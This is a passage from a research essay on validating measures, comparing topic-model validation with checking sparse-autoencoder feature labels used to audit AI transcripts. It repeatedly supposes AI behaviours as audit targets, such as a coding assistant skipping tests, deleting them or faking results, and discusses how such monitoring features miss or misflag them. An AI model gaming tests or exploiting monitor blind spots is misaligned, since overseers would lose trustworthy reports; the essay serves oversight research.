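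More recently, researchers have disagreed about what agreement with human coders proves. Desai and colleagues treat it as convergent validity. Pita (2026), in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons*, argues that it shows only reliability, since a language model can match the coders' answers by using a feature of the text that merely accompanies the construct. He cites, for example, a study by Matz and colleagues in which ChatGPT and human raters scored transcripts of speed dates for romantic attraction. Their scores correlated with each other at 0.21 to 0.35, but at only about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Both scored negation as a sign of rejection, although in these conversations it weakly predicted attraction.

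Swapping contact details is also an imperfect sign of attraction, so the study doesn't prove that the raters were wrong about what the daters felt. Campbell and Fiske's single scale, on which agreement is stronger evidence the more the two methods differ, seems the best way to weigh these results. Language models learn from human writing and probably share many human reading habits, so agreement between a model and a person is some evidence that a measure is valid, but weaker evidence than agreement between either of them and a record of what happened afterwards.

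Researchers also disagree about whether validity includes the effects of using a test. Messick included them, but James Popham replied in 1997 that they matter and should be treated separately from validity. On either view, a feature that is good enough for flagging may not be good enough for a company to use in deciding whether to release a model.

### What researchers report in practice

Published work falls well short of these standards. Ying and colleagues examined every article that mentioned topic models in three leading political science journals between January 2018 and January 2021. Of the 20 articles, 19 printed lists of words for at least some topics, and more than half reported no other validation. Four reported how well the model fitted the data, and five reported a check of individual topics' meaning designed for that particular study. Ying and colleagues considered only one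 of those five checks extensive. In that one, Parthasarathy and colleagues studied public deliberations in India and compared their topics with theoretical predictions and with survey answers from people who had watched the meetings. Some of the other researchers probably did more validation than they reported, and a few weren't using topics as measures.

A much larger review, by Bernhard-Harrer, Tolochko and Boomgaarden, covers 789 studies published between 2004 and early 2022. The studies mentioned 445 differently described methods of validating a topic model. Merging duplicates and close relatives reduced these to 138, of which only 32 appeared in at least 1% of the studies. The search required a word beginning with "valid", so the sample excluded studies that never raised the subject. The variety matters more if different methods favour different models. *Topic Model Validation Methods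 and their Impact on Model Selection and Evaluation* (Bernhard, Teuffenbach and Boomgaarden, 2023) notes that researchers often choose the model that looks useful or scores well statistically, with little systematic knowledge of whether different checks would favour the same one.

Language models have since taken over much of this work, and Desai and colleagues studied how social scientists validate them. They searched 2,143 papers from eight prominent journals and found 27 in which researchers had prompted a language model to measure a social concept. These papers contained 50 measurement tasks. In 29 of them, the researchers never defined the concept beyond a word or short phrase. For one task, they simply asked the model whether a post was offensive and requested a 1 or a 0. Only four tasks had prompts with a detailed definition of what to include and exclude.

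For eight tasks, the papers reported no validation. Of the 42 tasks with any validation, 28 had only one kind. Just over three-quarters of all the tasks had some convergent evidence, usually a comparison with human coding, but the comparisons were often weak. In eight tasks, researchers compared the model with an off-the-shelf tool, such as a program that counts words from fixed lists, and in six of those they never checked that the tool worked for the task. Some samples were tiny, including one of 50 posts from a collection of 68,000. If a category occurs in 1% of posts, a random sample of 50 will contain no example of it about 60% of the time.

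Desai and colleagues warn that relying on convergent evidence alone can carry the flaws of older measures into new ones. For example, a model that perfectly reproduces a bad coding scheme will get a perfect score. They also think vague definitions are riskier with language models than with human coders, who meet, argue and share some training. Researchers cannot trace where a model's understanding of a term such as "offensive" came from. They advise writing the definition down even when it doesn't go into the prompt, because without it researchers have nothing to validate the measure against.

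### A sequence of checks

In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) turn these standards into a procedure for measures built on embeddings, the vectors that language models use to represent texts. Researchers often call the distance between two embeddings "novelty" or "bias". Li and colleagues object that an embedding mixes the construct with topic, style, authorship and much else, so the distance could reflect any of these.

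A short proof shows why an unsupervised method may not recover the construct a researcher wants to measure. Suppose each text depends on a vector h = (c, z), where c is the construct, z contains the text's other attributes, and all the components are independent with the same normal distribution. For any rotation R, a model built on Rh can generate exactly the same texts as a model built on h. An unsupervised method uses only the texts, so nothing in its input favours c over a blend of c with topic and style. The proof doesn't carry over directly to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because their sparsity penalty favours directions that keep activations sparse. But there is no guarantee that one of these directions is the construct an auditor wants to measure.

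Before measuring anything, the researcher defines the construct, breaks it into parts, and lists what else might drive the score. They also collect texts that are clearly high, clearly low or borderline on the construct. Independent experts then examine how the measure ranks these texts and which cues seem responsible. This is a more demanding form of face validity because it includes low and borderline texts as well as the clearest examples of the construct.

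Next, the researcher designs the measure to reduce outside influences, for example by masking names or stripping out irrelevant passages. Li and colleagues also propose subtracting a baseline:

Ĉ = f(e_obs) − f(e_base)

f is the scoring function, e_obs represents the original text, and e_base represents a language model's rewrite of it, which is meant to remove the construct but keep the subject. If the assistant skips a failing test in the original transcript, for example, the rewrite might have it report the failure instead. Whatever the two versions share should largely cancel out. How well it cancels depends on the rewrite, which may change the tone or length as well as the behaviour.

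The finished measure goes through five checks, each reported on what Li and colleagues call a Validity Card:

1. Stability: whether the scores survive small, defensible changes, such as a similar encoder or a different aggregation rule.
2. Convergent validity: whether they agree with an independent measure, such as expert ratings, which must itself be reliable.
3. Discriminant and incremental validity: whether they contain anything beyond topic, style, length and the like.
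4. Known groups: whether they separate the clearly high texts from the clearly low ones.
5. Prediction: whether they relate to later outcomes as theory implies, and don't predict outcomes they have no business predicting.

Li and colleagues regard the third check as the most informative. It takes two steps. The first is to see how much of the score the outside attributes Z can explain:

Ĉ_i = α + Σ_k γ_k Z_k,i + ε_i

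The second is to predict an external label L, usually from human coders, and see whether the score improves on Z alone:

L_i = α + β Ĉ_i + Σ_k δ_k Z_k,i + u_i

A high correlation with human coding can't replace this check. A toxicity score may agree with human ratings because both the model and the raters treat African American dialect as toxic.

They tried the first and third checks on a score for gratitude, using GoEmotions, a collection of short online comments that people have labelled for emotion. The scores were fairly stable across eight versions of the measure, with an intraclass correlation of 0.85 (1 would mean that all eight agreed exactly). Length and style explained only 2% of the variation in the score, but topic explained 78%, which is a warning sign by their own rule. However, they derived the topic variables from the words in each comment, and people mostly express gratitude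 by writing "thanks", so variables meant to capture a nuisance also captured the vocabulary of gratitude.

The second step was more encouraging, as adding the score to Z raised the chance that a randomly chosen grateful comment would outrank an ungrateful one from 96.6% to 98.3%. The score therefore adds some information beyond Z, though it still counted a sarcastic "thank you" as gratitude. Auditors will face the same difficulty, since words like "skip" and "bypass" are both a possible confound for a "works around a check" feature and part of how a workaround appears in a transcript. They can't tell from a regression which role a word plays, so they need a definition of the behaviour, and texts in which the words occur without the behaviour or the behaviour without the words.

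Li and colleagues also coded 17 influential papers that proposed measures of social concepts. Eleven had rigorous evidence of reliability, but only one had rigorous convergent evidence, one had rigorous predictive evidence, and none had fully ruled out outside attributes like topic and style. Li and colleagues acknowledge that independent double-coding would make these counts more reliable. Convergent evidence was rare in their review but the most common kind in Desai and colleagues' review, partly because Li and colleagues gave only partial credit for comparisons with related proxies or neighbouring tasks.

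Applied to a feature labelled "works around a check", the standards lead to questions like these:

| Standard | Question about the feature |
|---|---|
| Explicit definition | What counts as a workaround? Does skipping a test with the user's permission? |
| Face validity | Do programmers who read the flagged transcripts see workarounds in them? |
| Reliability | Would another dictionary, layer or aggregation rule flag the same transcripts? |
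| Semantic validity | Do weak and strong activations concern the same thing, or does one label cover several? |
| Content validity | Does the feature catch every form of workaround, including deleted tests and faked results? |
| Convergent validity | Do people who haven't seen the flags pick out the same transcripts? |
| Discriminant validity | Does the feature stay inactive when the assistant only discusses skipping a test? |
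| Incremental validity | Does it identify workarounds better than transcript length and words like "skip" do? |
| Predictive validity | Does code from flagged sessions fail hidden tests more often? |
| Hypothesis validity | Does the feature fire more often when an honest solution is impossible and a workaround is easy? |

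## What went wrong with topic models, and why might it happen again?

Researchers have had more than twenty years to find out how unsupervised text categories go wrong, mostly by using latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) and its successors. LDA is the topic model that Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003) introduced in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*. It assumes that each document came about in three steps:

1. Draw the document's topic proportions, such as 70% defence and 30% budget.
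2. For each word position, draw one topic at random in those proportions.
3. Draw a word from that topic, which is a list of probabilities covering the whole vocabulary.

Nobody writes speeches like this, but the assumption makes the probability of any word easy to calculate:

P(w) = Σ_k θ_k P(w | k)

Here θ_k is the share of topic k in the document. Suppose "cost" has a probability of 0.01 in the defence topic and 0.05 in the budget topic. In a speech that is 70% defence and 30% budget, each word has a probability of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.022 of being "cost".

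A researcher has only the words, so the software works backwards from them to look for topics and proportions that would make the actual documents probable. The researcher chooses the number of topics beforehand. The software produces a list of word probabilities for each topic and a set of topic proportions for each document. A person then reads each topic's most probable words and adds a name, such as "defence" or "budget".

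### Better predictions, less meaningful topics

Early on, researchers often judged topic models by held-out likelihood, the probability that a model fitted to some of the documents gives to the words in the rest. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) asked whether the models that predicted best also had topics that made sense to people. They fitted three models (LDA, the older pLSI and the correlated topic model) to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 or 150 topics. Online workers then took two tests, with eight workers answering each item.

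In the word intrusion test, a worker saw a topic's five most probable words mixed with one "intruder", a word improbable in that topic but probable in another. If the five words belong together, the intruder should be easy to find. One LDA topic included "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" as the intruder, although it was one of the topic's own words.

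The topic intrusion test checked whether topics fitted the documents. The worker saw a document's title and opening sentences with four topics. Three had the largest shares of the document according to the model, and the fourth, the intruder, had a small share. The score is the log of the intruder's share divided by the share of the topic the worker rejected. If the worker rejects a topic with a 40% share and the intruder has 1%, the score is log(0.01/0.40), or about −3.7. Rejecting the intruder gives a perfect score of zero. People and models agreed well on narrow subjects, such as the Wikipedia article on the Lindy Hop, and poorly on the article "Book", which covers history, science and commerce.

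The correlated topic model usually predicted new text best, and on one of the two measures of prediction it did best in five of the six comparisons. But its topics did worst when tested with the workers, and across all the models, those with better likelihood tended to score lower on word intrusion.

The test may explain part of that result. The correlated topic model allows topics to occur together, so an intruder could come from a closely related topic and be hard to spot even when the topic is good. Later researchers also pointed out that eight workers per item is few. The evidence that predictive fit is a poor guide to meaning is therefore stronger than the evidence that improving the fit makes topics worse. Similarly, an SAE's dictionary can reconstruct activations more accurately without its features becoming any easier to name.

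### Coherence scores that replaced people

Having people judge every topic is slow, so researchers looked for a score that computers could calculate. They usually chose a coherence score based on NPMI, the measure that Jiang and colleagues used to find pairs of features that fire together. Here, it measures how often pairs of a topic's top words appear near each other in a reference collection, typically within ten words, compared with chance. In 2014, Lau and colleagues found that such scores correlated with human judgements of LDA and similar models. Developers then used the scores to choose between models, including new ones built on neural networks.

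*Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) examined 40 papers that presented neural topic models and claimed better coherence. None included a systematic human evaluation. Developers were relying on a coherence score that nobody had validated for neural topic models.

Hoyle and colleagues compared NPMI, an automated measure of topic coherence, with human judgements of topics from LDA and two neural models, D-VAE and ETM. They fitted each model to Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles, with 50 topics each. At least 15 people judged each topic, because the researchers calculated that eight were too few to detect real differences reliably. Some people rated how related the words were on a three-point scale, and others took a word intrusion test. D-VAE had clearly the highest NPMI scores, and LDA came second. The human judgements separated the models much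 less clearly. D-VAE did better on intrusion and LDA did better on ratings, and the average ratings all fell between 2.5 and 2.8.

Hoyle and colleagues then estimated how often a coherence score would mislead a developer. They drew two sets of 50 topics at random from the pool of 150, treated them as the output of two models, and tested whether the sets differed in coherence and in human scores. They repeated this 1,000 times. Depending on the articles, the reference collection and the task, 31% to 48% of the differences that were significant by NPMI did not correspond to a meaningful difference in the human scores. Another coherence score, C_v, did somewhat better, with a lowest rate of 19%.

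Much of the problem came from obscure words. One D-VAE topic consisted of abbreviations from company earnings reports, such as "6mo", "otc" and "qtr". These nearly always appear together, so the topic's NPMI was 0.56, but people rated it only 1.6 out of 3 on average. An LDA topic about New York's city government had an NPMI of only 0.09, yet everyone found its intruder word.

The human tests had weaknesses too. Only 23% of people found the intruder in a topic with words like "bedroom", "bath", "taxes" and "broker", which looks odd to anyone who doesn't know that the newspaper printed property listings. D-VAE's scores also rose when Hoyle and colleagues excluded answers from people who didn't know the words. An expert might have found its topics sensible. But even after this correction, the automated scores exaggerated the differences between models.

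Automated scores for SAE feature labels carry a similar risk if researchers check them against human judgments on one kind of dictionary and then use them on other kinds.

### Newer models, less stable topics

A coherence score doesn't measure whether the same topics would appear if the model were run again. In *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2022) compared the stability of topics from LDA and four neural models, using about 14,000 Wikipedia articles and 32,000 summaries of bills from the US Congress. They varied the number of topics from 25 to 200 and the vocabulary from 5,000 to 15,000 words. For every combination, they ran each model ten times with settings chosen at random from reasonable ranges.

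They matched the topics from each pair of runs as closely as possible and measured the distance between their ranked word lists, from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for rankings with nothing in common. LDA's average distances ranged from 0.22 to 0.41 across the combinations, and the neural models' from 0.38 to 0.84. LDA had the lowest average in every combination. Its topic about storms kept nearly the same ten words across all ten runs. D-VAE's storm topic began with "tropical", "mph" and "storm" in one run, but included "dvorak", "southwestward" and "conventionally" in the most distant run.

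These figures describe the words in each topic. An auditor cares more about which documents a category picks out, and even LDA did badly on that. When Hoyle and colleagues ranked documents by how much of a topic they contained, the distances between LDA's runs were 0.62 to 0.80. The measure gives most weight to the top of the ranking, so some of that distance may come from reshuffling among documents that all belong to the topic. Still, two runs can produce topics with almost the same word list, and therefore the same name, but quite different top-ranked documents.

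The neural models also matched human categories less well than LDA overall. The bills had 114 detailed subject labels, and Hoyle and colleagues assigned each bill to its largest topic to see whether bills in the same topic had the same label. On the adjusted Rand index, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match, LDA scored 0.34 with 50 topics and the neural models scored between 0.16 and 0.26. The gap was smaller for Wikipedia, where LDA scored 0.32 and the neural models scored between 0.26 and 0.31. With 200 topics, one neural model scored higher than LDA on Wikipedia.

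The random settings may have hurt the neural models more, because they have more settings that can be chosen badly. When Hoyle and colleagues gave every model fixed settings that had worked well on the other dataset, the neural models improved. LDA was still more stable and matched human categories better in most comparisons, down from nearly all of them. Combining a model's ten runs also helped, and the combined version matched human categories better than the median run in 97% of cases.

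Developers had mostly not looked for the problem. Of 35 recent papers proposing neural topic models, none compared the models' stability, and only six compared how well the models matched human categories.

### Choices that change the topics

LDA can also produce different topics depending on where its search begins, because the software starts from random or rough guesses and improves them until it can't find a better solution nearby. Social scientists have built tools for this problem. *TopicCheck*, by Chuang, Roberts and colleagues, presents an interactive way to line up topics from different runs. The software for the structural topic model, a variant that social scientists often use, includes a routine called *Analyze Stability of Local STM Mode*, which compares fits from different starting values with a reference fit. Researchers can use these tools to see how much the topics vary,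 but they still have to decide which version to report.

The number of topics in a model affects which subjects it can detect. Korenčić, Ristov and colleagues (2021), in *A Topic Coverage Approach to Evaluation of Topic Models*, took lists of topics that analysts had found useful in two earlier studies, one of political news and one of texts about microorganisms, and counted how many of them each new model recovered. Models with few topics detected only common subjects, while those with more topics also detected rare ones. The best models recovered 64% of the news topics and 44% of the biological ones.

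This was a fairly easy test, because the lists came from people interpreting the output of earlier topic models. Korenčić and colleagues chose them to give the models a fair chance, and expected very specific or very abstract concepts to be harder. A concept an auditor chooses for its importance, such as covert sabotage, has no such advantage.

They also found that neither coherence nor stability reliably identified the models that recovered the most topics. The stability result is relevant when auditors compare SAE dictionaries, whose training also starts from random values. If two dictionaries contain the same features, the training outcome is reproducible, but both may lack the feature the auditor needs.

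Preparing the text involves further choices, such as which common words to remove and how many rare ones to keep. When Hoyle and colleagues fitted 50 topics to the congressional bills, enlarging the vocabulary from 5,000 to 15,000 words raised the distance between runs from 0.56 to 0.76 for Scholar, a neural model, but only from 0.28 to 0.33 for LDA. Yet of the 40 papers in their earlier review, 30% prepared datasets inconsistently within the same paper, and almost a quarter described the preparation ambiguously.

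Some of these steps also change the population under study. In *What Users Think of Generative AI*, Hossain, Jahan and Shammo (2026) studied app store reviews of six generative AI apps. They removed reviews of fewer than ten words because these contained too little text for their topic model. This cut 66% of the English reviews, disproportionately short praise, so the remaining 17,012 are longer and more critical on average than the full set. Auditors make similar choices when they leave out short transcripts or count only the tokens that the audited model produced.

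### Reasoning from the name

Once a topic has a name, readers tend to think about the name rather than the words behind it. Hoyle and colleagues looked at 50 studies from outside computer science that applied topic models between 2019 and 2022. Of these, 94% used the model to discover categories for people to interpret, and about two-thirds of those gave the topics readable names. In 64% of the 50 studies, researchers also used the topic proportions to classify individual texts, so any mistake in a name could carry over into the findings.

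*Words Alone*, an essay on topic models in the humanities, suggests that the models may have a "placebo" effect. Scholars who feel able to explore a huge library quickly are more willing to ask big questions about it, whether or not the topics actually help them explore it. That can help discovery, since a scholar may still find something by reading the texts. It is more dangerous when the scholar reports the size of a topic as a finding.

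In the app review study, for example, Hossain and colleagues used BERTopic, which converts each review into an embedding, groups similar reviews and lists the words that distinguish each group. They gave the name "Language and trust" to a topic whose top words were "chinese", "language", "english", "app" and "answer". Its 253 reviews included both complaints about a software fault (DeepSeek answered English questions in Chinese) and political judgements (distrust of a Chinese company).

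The topic then became part of a "Trust Friction Score", which adds up the shares of an app's reviews that belong to each of six topics and express negative sentiment. The language topic is used to represent "geopolitical" friction, and it contributes 2.66 of DeepSeek's 6.51 percentage points, more than any other topic. But a user annoyed by an answer in the wrong language adds as much to this figure as a user who feared surveillance.

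Hossain and colleagues say the topic indicates distrust among some DeepSeek users but doesn't measure how common distrust is. A reader who sees only the table of scores will find a score for geopolitical friction, given to two decimal places, without this caveat. An SAE feature labelled "strategic manipulation" can mislead in the same way if its count appears in a summary table without the example texts.

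### Distinctive words and abstract themes

Hossain and colleagues also checked their topics against human coding. Two people independently assigned one of 12 themes to each of 300 reviews, without seeing the model's output. They agreed on 63% of the reviews, and one of them settled the rest. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.544 between the two people but only 0.241 between the model and the final human codes.

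| Theme | Agreement between topic model and human codes |
|---|---|
| Account problems | 75% |
| Comparison with other apps | 73% |
| Language | 67% |
| Usability | close to 0% |
| Trust | 0% |
| Privacy | 0% |

People who complain about their accounts write "phone", "number", "sign" and "email". Someone worried about privacy might mention data, the government, a strange advertisement or a conversation that reappeared, without ever using the word "privacy". The model put most reviews about trust, privacy and usability into large general topics such as "General positive experience". Pricing also seemed to form a clear topic, with words like "subscription", "free" and "pro". The evidence is its C_v coherence score of 0.76, the highest of any topic Hossain and colleagues discuss, which shows that the words belong together but not that the topic found the right reviews.

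The percentages for single themes are imprecise because the comparison used only the 234 reviews that BERTopic had assigned to a topic, about 20 per theme on average. The human coders also found the abstract themes harder to code, so not all of the disagreement is due to the model. A score of 0% may mean that the model had no category for the theme, in which case an auditor relying on it would still miss the theme. Hossain and colleagues merged 63 initial topics into 24, and none of the 20 largest has a name referring to privacy. Korenčić and colleagues likewise found that whether a news topic was abstract or concrete affected how well models recovered it.

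These results matter for SAEs because BERTopic did poorly on abstract themes despite using more than word counts. Its embeddings come from a language model that processes each sentence in context. Many of the behaviours that auditors worry about most, such as deception and manipulation, are like trust and privacy in that they have no fixed vocabulary. "Apologises" and "mentions software tests" are closer to account problems, which have more distinctive vocabulary. An auditor who finds that a few features with distinctive vocabulary work well has learned little about the others.

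### The mathematical link with SAEs

SAEs may be mathematically related to topic models. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, 2026) derives the SAE training objective from a version of LDA that generates vectors instead of words. In this continuous topic model, each topic is a direction in embedding space. As in LDA, a document has topic proportions θ, but each draw from a topic contributes a short vector of random length that points roughly in that topic's direction. The document's embedding D is the sum of these vectors plus random noise.

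| | LDA | Continuous topic model | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it explains | The words in a document | The document's embedding D | An activation vector or embedding |
| A topic or feature | Probabilities over words | A direction | A column of W_dec |
| Amount in a given text | A proportion | A proportion times total strength | The feature's activation |

The derivation needs three assumptions. First, a document consists of a very large number of very small contributions, whose total stays finite. Second, every contribution from a topic points in exactly the same direction. Third, the total strengths of different topics are independent given the document's proportions. Under the first assumption, the possible embeddings form smooth clouds around an average, which suits the squared error that SAEs minimise. With only a few large contributions, the embeddings would form separate clumps.

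Let s be the total strength of all the contributions, and let W be the matrix whose columns are the topic directions. The embedding is then sWθ plus normally distributed noise with variance σ². The derivation looks for the values of s and θ that are most probable given D and the assumptions made beforehand, known as the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. This is the same as minimising

‖D − sWθ‖² / (2σ²) + βs + (1 − κ) log s + Σ_k (1 − α_k) log θ_k

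The first term measures how badly the topics reconstruct the embedding. The other terms come from the prior distributions of s and θ, that is, what the model assumes about them before it is given D. β and κ describe the prior for total strength, and the α_k describe the prior for topic proportions. If κ and every α_k equal 1, both logarithmic terms disappear. Writing a = sθ for the strength of each topic, and noting that the proportions add up to 1, s is simply the sum of the entries in a. What remains is

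‖D − Wa‖² / (2σ²) + β‖a‖₁

Multiplying this by 2σ² gives the SAE objective L with λ = 2σ²β, apart from the fixed offset in the decoder. The sparsity penalty therefore corresponds to assuming that large total strengths are exponentially less likely than small ones.

The actual shares of the topics in a document vary randomly around θ. Girrbach and Akata replace them with θ itself because the two are close when κ is large, but the last step of their derivation sets κ to 1, where the two can be far apart. For SAEs that keep only the K largest activations, they give a separate version of the derivation that fixes the number of active topics in advance, and they present this as an approximation to the full calculation.

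The same objective also follows from simpler assumptions, without documents, topics or proportions. If the noise is normal and each activation has an independent exponential prior, the MAP estimate minimises this sum. The derivation shows that an SAE can be read as a topic model, but it doesn't exclude other readings.

The calculation supports treating SAE features as themes that combine to make up a text, and gives auditors a good reason to apply the standards social scientists developed for topics. But it takes the directions as given, so it doesn't show that training will find directions that match deception or manipulation. Nor does it imply that SAEs must repeat every failure of topic models. Hasty naming, for example, is a habit of researchers that the mathematics doesn't require.

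Girrbach and Akata also tested SAEs as practical topic models on five collections of reviews, news and social media posts. They trained an SAE with 3,072 features on each collection, worked out which words went with each feature, and merged similar features into 50 to 500 topics. With 50 topics, a language model judge found the intruding word 54% of the time for the SAE topics and 45% of the time for topics from the best of eight neural topic models. With 500 topics, the figures were 40% and 32%.

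This is encouraging, but the comparison left out LDA, which had beaten most neural models in the 2022 study by Hoyle and colleagues. The scores also depend heavily on the test. The judge found D-VAE's intruders only 21% of the time, not far above the one in six expected by chance, whereas people in the 2021 study by Hoyle and colleagues found most of them. That study used different texts and drew the words from each topic's top 10 instead of its top 20. Finally, the test assessed merged topics, while auditors usually count individual features.

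### Where the comparison breaks down

SAE features come from activations that encode context. LDA counts words, so it treats "I fixed the bug and did not skip the test" and "I skipped the test and did not fix the bug" as nearly the same document. A language model's activations can distinguish them, so an SAE feature could too. This is a real advantage, but BERTopic's trouble with trust and privacy shows that contextual embeddings don't guarantee good categories. Girrbach and Akata point out that embeddings also encode sentiment, style and document length, any of which might end up in a feature.

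The derivation also treats each document as a single vector, but most SAEs that auditors use process one token at a time. Under the topic model interpretation, each token in a transcript is therefore a small document with its own mixture of themes. The derivation doesn't include a way to combine thousands of these mixtures into one value for the transcript, so it can't help an auditor choose between the maximum, the mean and the sum. Even for a single vector, Girrbach and Akata warn that a theme's activation doesn't always match its importance.

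In LDA, a document's topic proportions have to add up to 1, so when one topic grows, the others must shrink. If a coding assistant began adding a long apology to every answer, the share of every other topic would fall even if the rest of the text stayed the same. SAE activations don't have to add up to a fixed total, so a feature for working around checks can stay at the same level while a feature for apologies rises. This makes trends in single features easier to interpret.

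Researchers normally fit a topic model to the texts they want to study, whereas auditors usually reuse a fixed dictionary trained on other texts. Girrbach and Akata also did this when they applied a dictionary of 49,152 features, trained on 480 million passages from Wikipedia and other web pages, to written descriptions of Japanese woodblock prints. A fixed dictionary is useful for comparisons because it applies the same features to every version of a model, and running it twice on the same transcripts gives the same activations. But reusing a dictionary only hides the effect of random starting values, because everyone who uses it depends on the outcome of one training run.

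The largest practical difference is the number of features. A researcher with 50 topics can read 20 documents for each in a few days. Jiang and colleagues had more than 60,000 labelled features, and at ten minutes per feature the same reading would take over 10,000 hours. A large dictionary is more likely to include features for rare behaviours, which small topic models tend to miss. But it also gives an auditor far more chances to find a label that fits an existing suspicion, and nobody will have checked most of those labels against the texts.

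## Does a feature's label say what the feature responds to?

People can't read 20 texts for each of 60,000 labels, so researchers usually check SAE labels with a second language model, which receives a label and predicts where the feature fires. This automates two of the social scientists' checks, face validity (whether the label looks right beside the texts) and semantic validity (whether the texts share one meaning).

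### How a label gets its score

The method began with neurons, the individual units of a network. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write explanations of all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. They scored each explanation by simulation, in which a model receives the explanation and a text and predicts how strongly the neuron fires on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

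A high simulation score turned out to be weak evidence that an explanation is accurate. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested whether the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 had rated as best explained fired on all and only the texts their explanations described. The neurons fired in 64% of the cases where their explanations predicted they would. SAE features generally score better than neurons, so this figure doesn't carry over to them, but it shows that an explanation with a high score can be much less accurate than a reader would assume.

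Simulation also takes a lot of compute, because the model makes a prediction for each token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) replaced it with yes-or-no questions. In detection, the scoring model gets the label and some short excerpts, and predicts which excerpts contain any token on which the feature fires. In fuzzing, each excerpt has certain tokens marked, and the model predicts whether those are the tokens on which the feature fires. A label that names the right word but ignores its context can do well at fuzzing and worse at detection, so it helps to run both.

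They estimate that detection costs $588 per 100,000 features with an open model, fuzzing $676 and simulation at least $3,600. At that rate, running detection on every label Jiang and colleagues used would cost about $360.

Paulo and colleagues also had people rate, on a four-point scale, how well 81 labels described particular excerpts. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. So fuzzing and detection, which take less compute than simulation, correlate with the human ratings about as strongly.

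### How a wrong label can pass

EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow.

A feature fires whenever a text describes someone skipping or disabling a check. It fires most strongly when a coding assistant skips a software test, and more weakly when, say, a pilot skips a checklist. An easy test of its label uses the 50 texts on which it fires most strongly, all about coding assistants, and 50 random texts on which it is silent, one of which happens to mention a test. A harder test uses 50 texts from the whole range of activation, only 20 of them about coding assistants, and 50 silent texts, of which 40 mention a test that nobody skips. Assume that the scoring model applies each label perfectly:

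| Label | Easy test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions a test or check (too broad) | 99% | 60% |
| A coding assistant skips a test (too narrow) | 100% | 70% |
| Someone skips or disables a check (right) | 100% | 100% |

The easy test can't separate the three labels, though they would lead an auditor to different conclusions. Suppose the feature fires in 30 of 1,000 coding sessions. In 10 the assistant skips a test, and in the other 20 a user complains that a colleague skipped one. An auditor using the narrow label would report that the assistant skips tests in 3% of sessions, three times the true rate. An auditor using the broad label would report that tests come up in 3% of sessions, when they probably come up in nearly all of them. A label that is too narrow therefore produces false flags, and one that is too broad produces misses.

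Even the 99% is less impressive than it looks, because half the texts in the test activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues put the share for a typical SAE feature below 0.01% of excerpts. The broad label wrongly matched one random text in 50. At that rate, if the feature activates on one excerpt in 10,000, the label would wrongly match about 200 excerpts for every one that activates the feature.

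### Strong and weak activations

The choice of examples affects the label as well as the test. Paulo and colleagues wrote labels for more than 500 features from examples chosen in different ways. They then scored each label on 100 excerpts that did not activate the feature and 100 that did, with ten of the active excerpts from each tenth of the feature's activation range. Labels written from the strongest examples were concise, specific and better at ruling out inactive excerpts, but their accuracy fell faster as activations got weaker. Labels written from the whole range lost less accuracy on weak activations but were sometimes too vague to be useful. A test that used only the strongest examples would not have shown this difference.

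A label written from a feature's top examples is least reliable when the feature is weakly active. This matters a great deal for auditors who use a low threshold, because many of their tags will come from weak activations if one weakly active token is enough to tag a transcript. Jiang and colleagues avoid some of this problem by drawing their ten active phrases at random. An auditor with a high threshold, like Anthropic's 99th percentile, has less to worry about, provided that someone tested the label on activations that strong.

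The excerpts are also short. Paulo and colleagues used 32 tokens at a time and expected poor descriptions of features that depend on longer contexts. If a model makes a promise and breaks it 5,000 tokens later, no 32-token excerpt will include both, so a label such as "breaks a promise" could only come from passages that mention promise-breaking outright.

### Texts that fit the label and leave the feature silent

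A label's examples all activate the feature, so they can't show how often the feature fails to fire on similar texts. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured this without using labels. For each feature, they collected 15 short excerpts on which it fired, mostly those that activated it most strongly. They asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar texts and recorded the share on which the feature fired. Because the prompt doesn't include a label, a bad label can't lower the feature's score. When they added automatically generated labels to the prompt, the new texts activated the features less often, apparently because some labels were too general.

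Most features did well, but of the 1,347 with an interpretation score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. Ten texts give only a rough estimate of a single feature's sensitivity, but chance explains few of these low scores. If every feature had a true sensitivity of 0.85, only about 13 of the 1,347 would score 0.5 or below. An auditor who picked one of the 82 because its label scored well would miss at least half the cases most similar to the feature's own examples.

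The generated texts might not have resembled the originals, so Tian and colleagues had annotators rate 102 texts without knowing which were generated. The annotators, who included at least one of the researchers, rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples. They rated 83% of the 24 real examples the same way. These samples were small, but a large difference would have shown up.

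Larger dictionaries had lower average sensitivity. For Google's Gemma 2 2B, it was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in dictionaries of a million. The same trend appeared in seven SAE designs. One known cause is absorption, in which a more specific feature fires in place of a general one. An auditor might choose a large dictionary for its rare and specific features, but its features will also tend to miss more of the text their labels describe.

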